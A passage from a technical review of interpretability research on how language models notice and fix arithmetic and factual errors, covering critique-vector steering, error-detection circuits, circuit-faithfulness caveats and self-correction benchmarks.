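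Runs without inserted mistakes also suggest that the models solve the problem again when they answer. When they reached a wrong conclusion on GSM8K on their own, they corrected it in the answer in only 5% to 11% of cases, judging by the reported shares. A fresh attempt easily gets 3 + 4 right, but it tends to repeat a mistake that the model made itself. The models could also correct inserted mistakes more often because those are easier to notice, so the difference isn't conclusive.

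Some evidence does suggest that models detect errors. Yee and colleagues compared errors that made a number too large by 1 with errors that made it too large by 101, and all three models recovered more often from the larger errors. In Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, most of the increase came from silent recoveries. If the written number had no effect on the models, they would have recovered equally often from both sizes of error, so it must have affected them in some way.

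The GPT-4 experiments also varied where the wrong number appeared. The model recovered most often when it could copy the right number from earlier text, less often when the error was in a calculation, and least often when the same wrong number appeared twice. This resembles what happens with Jane's 16 apples, although GPT-4 is a much larger model and had to continue the reasoning instead of judging it.

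A direct test for the R1 models would be to block the answer's attention to the written 6 and everything that follows from it. If the model still wrote 7 as often as before, it would not have needed to detect the mistake to do so. Adding "Wait" shows that the models can find many of these mistakes when prompted to look again. With "Wait" added, silent corrections became less common on GSM8K because the models corrected more of the mistakes in their reasoning.

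### The critique vector

To find the internal basis of the silent corrections, Phan and colleagues compared two runs for each of 1,000 questions. One was an undisturbed run with correct reasoning. The other contained an inserted mistake and wrong reasoning but ended with the correct answer. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the answer and took the mean difference between the runs at each layer $\ell$:

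$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(h^{(\ell)}_{\text{mistake}}(q) - h^{(\ell)}_{\text{undisturbed}}(q)\right)$$

They call this the critique vector. The unembedding links it to words such as "Wait" and "however" in the 32-billion-parameter R1 model and to "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B.

The two runs differ in more than error detection, however, because only one has a wrong conclusion in its context and an answer that contradicts it. To examine this, the researchers took a probe that separated the two kinds of run and applied it to answers that stayed wrong after an inserted mistake. It classified 64% to 68% of them as silent corrections, compared with at least 98% of the actual silent corrections. The researchers consider the lower figures close to the 50% of a random classifier. But the probe's other category was undisturbed runs, so if it responded only to successful corrections,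 it should have put almost all the wrong answers in that category. It evidently also responds to the presence of wrong reasoning.

A new probe, trained to separate corrected from uncorrected answers, reached AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.99 on GSM8K. Both kinds of answer follow wrong reasoning, so the probe can't separate them by whether the reasoning was correct. But the corrected answers contradict that reasoning, while the uncorrected ones repeat it. The activations are averaged over the whole answer, so the probe could be detecting the contradiction after the model has written it. The critique vector may therefore represent a departure from the earlier text instead of error detection. Either would fit words like "Wait" and "however" equally well.

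Adding the vector changes what the models do, whatever it represents. Qwen3-4B normally answered 77% of GSM8K questions correctly after a mistake was inserted. Adding the vector at one layer raised accuracy to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to slightly above 50%. The vector had a smaller effect on finding errors in given solutions. Accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points in all four models on ProcessBench, a set of human-annotated maths solutions, and by 1 to 7 points on the error-finding tasks by Tyen and colleagues. Adding the vector also made Qwen3-4B somewhat more likely to reject correct solutions. Steering with the embedding of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect.

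In one example that closely resembles Jane's problem, a solution claims that 7 + 2 + 20 = 30. The 32-billion-parameter R1 model checked it, wrote "9 + 20 = 30" and accepted it. With the critique vector, the model wrote 29 and rejected the solution. Without the vector, it apparently repeated the number it had just read, so writing out the sum again was not an independent check.

In another example, Bailey has $100 after receiving $5 a week for 8 weeks, and the inserted text contains the error 5 × 8 = 30. The same model answered that she started with $70 and checked this by adding 70 + 30 to get 100. The check succeeds because it reuses the wrong 30, much as Jane's solution passes when both numbers are 16. With the vector added, the model recalculated 5 × 8 and corrected the answer to $60.

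### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies steer with different directions and mostly test them on different kinds of errors.

| | Error direction (Yuan) | Critique vector (Phan) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison behind it | wrong solutions with right ones | right answers after a mistake with right answers in undisturbed runs |
| Activations | last token of the solution | average over the final answer |
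| Models in the steering tests | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B | three R1 models and Qwen3-4B |
| Intervention | subtract the direction | add the direction |
| Main source of errors | the model itself | mistakes inserted by the researchers |
| Outcome | between −6 and +4 points | large gains after inserted mistakes, small gains in finding errors |

Subtracting a sign of difficulty or failure does not specify what the model should do instead. The critique vector seems to make a model less likely to accept what is already written. This helps when the model can do the calculation and only has to stop relying on a wrong number, but much less when the model made the mistake itself.

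Results on ordinary problems support this reading. On MATH-500 without inserted mistakes, the critique vector changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.4 percentage points. Several scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed the same or fell slightly, although Phan and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. The clearest gain on a large test was on GSM8K, where Qwen3-4B improved from 57.7% to 62.9%. The same model answers 96% of these questions correctly elsewhere in the paper, so the steering tests must have used conditions that made the task harder. Neither direction, then, has improved answers by much when the errors are the models' own.

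### Correcting only when something goes wrong

Both studies apply their vector throughout the text, even where the reasoning is fine. In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) intervene only when the model seems to be going wrong. They compared right and wrong solutions to the same problems, which keeps difficulty constant, and found that the outputs of a few attention heads drift in characteristic directions when a solution goes wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only some of the heads they examined separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.65.

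For each selected head, the rows of a matrix $B$ contain the main directions of this drift, and $\mu$ is the head's average output in correct solutions. While the model writes, the method measures how far the current output $a$ has moved in these directions. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it removes some or all of that movement:

$$\tilde{a} = a - \alpha\, B^{\top}B\,(a - \mu)$$

This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.8% to 53.0% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 61.4% to 64.8% in a small Gemma 4 model. On GSM8K, the gains were 0.7 and 1.4 points. The confidence intervals overlap, and Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 was only 49.2% to 50.2% with other strengths of the correction. The true gain may therefore be closer to two points than to five, but the result weakens the claim that signs of an error can never help to fix it.

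The 2025 study *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* maps how a model's internal features influence each other and finds measurable differences between correct and incorrect arithmetic steps. In one case, the model was about to carry out the wrong calculation, and amplifying a feature for multiplication made it carry out the right one. This single example cannot show how often the method works, but it suggests that strengthening the missing part of a calculation may be more effective than suppressing a general sign of failure.

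### A signal that reaches the verdict

The strongest evidence that models use an internal error signal comes from factual questions. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions. They then showed the model its answers, asked whether each was correct, and let it answer again. The model confirmed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

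The researchers looked at the line break directly after the answer, where the model has processed the question and the answer but not the request to check it. A probe on layer 30 predicted the later verdict with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.91 for the best combination of stated confidence, answer probabilities and actual correctness. Unlike the probes above, this one predicts whether the model will call its answer correct, not whether the answer is correct.

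The activations also contained a little information about which errors the model could fix. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.61 which changes would succeed, while the model's stated confidence and output probabilities predicted this no better than chance. The effect was stronger when the researchers replaced the model's answers with other wrong ones.

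To test whether the verdict depends on this signal, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages. They measured $d'$, which is 0 when a model's verdicts do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones and rises as they distinguish them better. The replacement lowered $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original layer 30 activation at the line break raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the drop. Restoring activations at some later positions had no effect, even though probes could also predict the verdict from them.

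In the opposite test, overwriting the activation at the line break alone with an average did not impair error detection, so the signal there is sufficient for much of the effect but not necessary. The last token of the answer seems to carry much of the same information. At layer 27, overwriting the activation at that token alone left a $d'$ of 0.82, while overwriting both positions reduced it to 0.31.

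The restored activation may also contain a copy of the answer, which later layers could evaluate from scratch. The experiment therefore shows that information at the line break can affect the verdict, but not that the model has finished its evaluation there. Similarly, copying the computed sum into an early layer of Qwen-2.5-1.5B changed the verdict without showing how the model used the sum.

The trivia questions differ from Jane's problem because a model may recognise that a name doesn't fit a question without being able to recall the right one. In Jane's problem, "16" is a plausible number of apples, and the model can't tell that it is wrong without adding 5 and 8. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to use a signal like the one they found to decide when to go back and try again. Such a signal could catch an arithmetic error only if it included the computed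 sum.

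## How far the circuit findings can be generalised

The detailed account of how models check sums comes from four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, which answered in one word whether single-digit additions were correct. Whether it applies to other models depends partly on how well it describes these four.

### What the search can miss

Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that edge attribution patching does not guarantee a complete circuit. The method estimates each edge's effect from the gradient at a single point, the error-free prompt. Suppose an edge carries 0 on the error-free prompt and 2 on the error prompt, and the component that receives this value responds only to values above 1. Actually patching the edge would activate the component, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the edge scores zero and the search leaves it out.

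A newer variant, EAP-IG, reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares it with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal. The study looked for circuits for six tasks, including addition, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The two methods' scores for the same example correlated only weakly, at 0.36 on average. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one). EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

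These circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, so the figures do not apply directly to circuits made of edges. Bertolazzi and colleagues also used only one search method, and another might have produced a noticeably different circuit.

### What a faithful circuit has to do

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on what replaces the parts of the network outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that runs a known program, which outputs at each position the share of letters so far that are "x". One of the transformer's edges matters only because it carries information about the token's position. Setting this edge to zero breaks the program, so by this test the edge belongs to the circuit. Replacing its value with the one from another text changes nothing, since the positions are the same in both texts, so by this second test the edge does not belong.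 Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task.

This applies to Jane's solution too. The prompt with "5 + 8 = 16" and its error-free partner contain the same operands, so the activations outside the circuit still encode the 5 and the 8 even if they come from the partner. A faithfulness of 100% therefore shows that the circuit can pass on the difference between the two prompts, but not whether it could detect the error without those outside activations.

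A stricter test would replace everything outside the circuit with averages over prompts with many different numbers, which would remove information about the operands. If a new search then found a faithful circuit with no edges from the operands, this would be strong evidence that the model does not use them.

### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

Bertolazzi and colleagues discarded every pair that a model got wrong, then used the circuits to explain why models miss errors. In September 2026, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tested whether circuits can support this kind of explanation. Its main task is predicting a name. For example, GPT-2 small should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The model gave the wrong name a higher probability in 884 of 100,000 prompts.

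The researchers ran four circuits on their own, replacing the rest of the network's activations with averages, and counted how often each circuit chose the same name as the full model.

| How the circuit was found | Size | Faithfulness | Model's correct choices reproduced | Model's errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by hand | 26 heads | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, which tests and removes edges one by one | 402 edges | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
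| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep | about 260 edges | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The model chooses between only two names, so a circuit that fails to reproduce one of GPT-2's errors gives the right answer. The hand-built circuit gave the right answer on about 85% of the prompts that GPT-2 got wrong. Its 96% faithfulness doesn't show this because errors make up less than 1% of the prompts.

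The numbers also depend on the ablation method. When the replacement activations came from another prompt, which is closer to the arithmetic study's method, the circuits reproduced 18% to 51% of the errors and 91% to 98% of the correct choices.

One possible explanation is that most errors are near-ties, which any small deviation can reverse. The researchers therefore compared errors with correct choices that were equally close. This narrowed the gap on some multiple-choice science questions, but a gap remained in every circuit for the name task. In a task about documenting computer code, however, one circuit reproduced a slightly larger share of the errors (69.4%) than of the correct choices (65.6%).

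To find out what the hand-built circuit lacked, the researchers made 63 additions to it, each an attention head at a particular token position. On 26,000 new prompts with 225 errors, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct choices fell by only 0.4 percentage points. With random additions of the same structure, the circuit reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors.

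Some of the restored heads carried information about the object being given. In a prompt containing "gave a bone to", for example, the researchers replaced what these heads had read at "bone" with what they would have read at "snack". Such substitutions restored the right name in 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced. The object is irrelevant to who receives it, so it is easy to leave out of an account of how the model solves the task.

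### Which arithmetic results escape the objection

The objection is most serious for the errors that the models should have caught by comparing the written numbers. Qwen-2.5-1.5B misjudges about 40% of the pairs with a single error, and its circuit does not explain these mistakes. Some detail of the wording might affect the model's judgement, as the object did in GPT-2.

The account of consistent errors is better supported, because it predicts that the models will accept them, and they mostly do. Bertolazzi and colleagues also ran two experiments on the prompts where the models failed, patching the consistency heads in one and copying the sum to an early layer in the other. Both experiments used the full model, so neither relies on a circuit that reproduces errors. Each change can turn a wrong verdict into a right one, although the scaling of the patched attention complicates the patching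 result. This does not establish that the circuit produces the wrong verdict in a normal run.

The missing test would run the circuit on its own on consistent errors:

1. Collect many consistent errors and sort them by whether the full model accepts or rejects them.
2. Run the circuit on each one, and overwrite everything outside it with activations from a solution with a single error.
3. Measure how often the circuit and the model agree, separately for the accepted and the rejected solutions.
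4. Compare the result with random circuits of the same size.

Step 2 tests the circuit better if the activations come from a solution with a single error. These activations favour "invalid", so the circuit would have to produce "valid" against them. The usual source is the error-free solution, but the model also outputs "valid" for it, so the overwritten parts would favour "valid" whatever the circuit did.

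Step 3 needs separate figures because a circuit that always output "valid" would agree with Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B on more than 95% of consistent errors. Phi-3-Mini would be the most informative model to test. It judges 41% of the pairs correctly, so a good circuit would have to predict *which* consistent errors the model accepts.

### Is the circuit specific to checking?

A circuit can be necessary for a task because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani tested this by setting the components of one task's circuit to zero and measuring accuracy on all six tasks. For EAP-IG circuits made of heads and MLPs, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did. With relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points.

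Circuits of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. But they varied from one example to the next. With EAP-IG, the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% in circuits of heads and MLPs.

Addition was a partial exception. Li and Subramani disabled only the components that the addition circuit did not share with another task's circuit, which removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Computing a sum therefore seems to depend on some fairly specialised components. The study did not include a task in which the model checks a sum.

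One of the five models was Llama-3.2-3B, and Bertolazzi and colleagues studied its instruction-trained version. The six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. The late MLPs in the error-detection circuits may be similar all-purpose components, which is another reason to be cautious in interpreting the edges shared by the circuits for the two types of error.

The concern is smaller for the attention heads at the final answer, because an edge into one head at one token position is much more specific than an entire MLP. A good control would ask the model a question without numbers, such as whether the solution names the same person as the problem. If disabling the consistency heads also made the model worse at noticing that "Jane" had become "Mary", the heads would be comparing tokens in general.

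### Number comparison in other model families

Models from different families may also solve the same task in different ways. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, using questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", which six models answered with at least 98% accuracy. They patched each attention head between a question and its copy with the numbers swapped. An effect of 1 would mean the head alone could account for the whole difference between "Yes" and "No".

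| Model | Layers | Layer of the strongest head | Its effect | Effect of the second-strongest head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In the Qwen models, one or two heads seem to create the signal. When Bhardia and colleagues plotted the residual stream along its two directions of greatest variation, questions with the answers "Yes" and "No" were mixed together before the layer of the strongest head and clearly separate after it. In Llama, they were already separate at layer 13, two layers before the strongest head. In Gemma, they began to separate around layer 18, seven layers before the strongest head. The researchers conclude that the Qwen circuit does not apply to Llama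 and Gemma, where the computation is spread over more components.

The evidence for a widely distributed computation is stronger in Gemma than in Llama. Llama's strongest head stands out from the next one more clearly than in any of the Qwen models, which doesn't fit a widely distributed computation. The plots show only the two directions of greatest variation, so they could also miss an earlier signal in Qwen that lies outside them. Still, given the differences between models, the consistency heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues found in three model families may not play the same role in each.

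Deciding which number is larger is a different task from deciding whether two numbers match, but the heads for the two tasks also differ in depth. In the Qwen models, the strongest larger-number heads are about 60% to 67% of the way up the layers, while the consistency heads in the two smaller Qwen models are just below the middle. Computed sums are often available at the greater depth, so the depth of the larger-number heads is evidence that training could have produced a late check of Jane's sum.

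### A comparison that depends on the format

Even a single model can compare numbers correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger. The model always answered correctly when the question was in a simple format ending in "Answer:". It always chose 9.11 when the question and answer were labelled "Q:" and "A:", and nearly always did so in its own chat format.

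Copying the attention patterns of layer 10 from the simple format into the question-and-answer format corrected the mistake, and copying them the other way produced it. The same intervention in layer 9 or 11 did not work. According to Sandoval, any eight of layer 10's 16 even-numbered heads were enough, while seven were too few and the odd-numbered heads had no effect.

The evidence for this division between even and odd heads is weak. The main result comes from 1,000 runs of a single question at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable token, so the repeated runs add almost no information. Sandoval also tried four other pairs of numbers. Only two of the five pairs produced the mistake, and the repair worked for one but failed for the other, 10.9 and 10.11. The paper's 80% success rate seems to include the three pairs that needed no repair. The paper also reports a 0%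 success rate for a single head in one place and 100% for each even-numbered head on its own in another.

The evidence for an effect of format is more convincing, and it matters for Jane's problem. The eight templates in the arithmetic study have much the same structure, and the researchers put every prompt in the model's chat format. A circuit that works for all eight may not explain the model's verdict when the arithmetic appears in a table, in code or in plain text without chat markers.

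### Error detection in larger models

Studies of larger models mostly measure what the models write, without tracing circuits. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open models without reasoning training the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the wrong answer is at the start of the model's own response, and the model continues from there. The difference between them gives what Tsui calls the blind spot:

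$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's own response}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the 14 models, which include Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models from 2024. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025).

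Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the usual instruction data, the median example contains no words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without further training, so the models could often correct errors they would otherwise have left alone.

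The researcher had inserted most of these errors. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own natural errors when these were presented as a user's, so the blind spot explains only a small part of such errors. Jane's solution is in the user's message, which should be the easier case, but the small models had to judge it immediately, while the models in Tsui's tests could write up to 1,024 tokens.

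Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three older models about their own wrong solutions to grade-school maths problems.

| Model | Released | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Corrected when asked to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | version not given | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% |

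The differences in recognition are hard to interpret because the test contained no correct solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. The figure for DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest of the three models, comes from 5 corrections in 30 attempts and has a confidence interval of 6% to 35%. It is therefore weak support for Li's argument that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct. These results can't be applied to the models of late 2026.

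*Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) covers a wider range of sizes, with 13 models from 3 billion parameters up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Each model had to finish a partial solution that contained a wrong equation, such as "9 * 4 = 15". Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy, and the loss shrank steeply with size. The larger models also differ in age and training, so size may not be the only reason. As with the silent corrections, a correct final answer does not show that the model noticed the error.

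### What current models can check

Current frontier models can reliably check grade-school arithmetic and catch errors such as "5 + 8 = 16" when they write out their reasoning. The reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, already found most of the mistakes in the multistep arithmetic task that had been hard for GPT-4. Models now also find errors in mathematical proofs, where there is often no single number to recalculate.

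*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared frontier models with smaller open ones on this task. The smaller models missed errors more often, by an average of 13.3 percentage points, but false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. The researchers then searched for prompts that focus a model on different kinds of mistakes. With 12 such prompts, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, caught 137 of 140 errors.

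That result counts what the 12 prompts found between them, and each additional prompt is also another chance of a false alarm. If each one wrongly rejected 5% of correct proofs, independently of the others, and a single rejection were enough, the combined check would reject

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

of correct proofs. The experiment is still good evidence that the model could recognise almost all of these errors and often missed them only because of how it approached the proof. "Small" is also relative here, since GPT-OSS-120B has more than 30 times as many parameters as Phi-3-Mini.

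These successes do not show how a frontier model would judge Jane's solution if it had to answer immediately. With more layers, it might finish an easy sum early enough to compare it with the written result, or it might have learned in training to make the comparison later. Researchers could test this without access to the model's internals by turning off written reasoning and asking for one-word verdicts on consistent errors. The calculations should range from 5 + 8 to the hardest the model can complete in a single step. If the model rejected wrong answers to the easy calculations but accepted them for the hard ones, the timing of the computation would probably still limit its checking.
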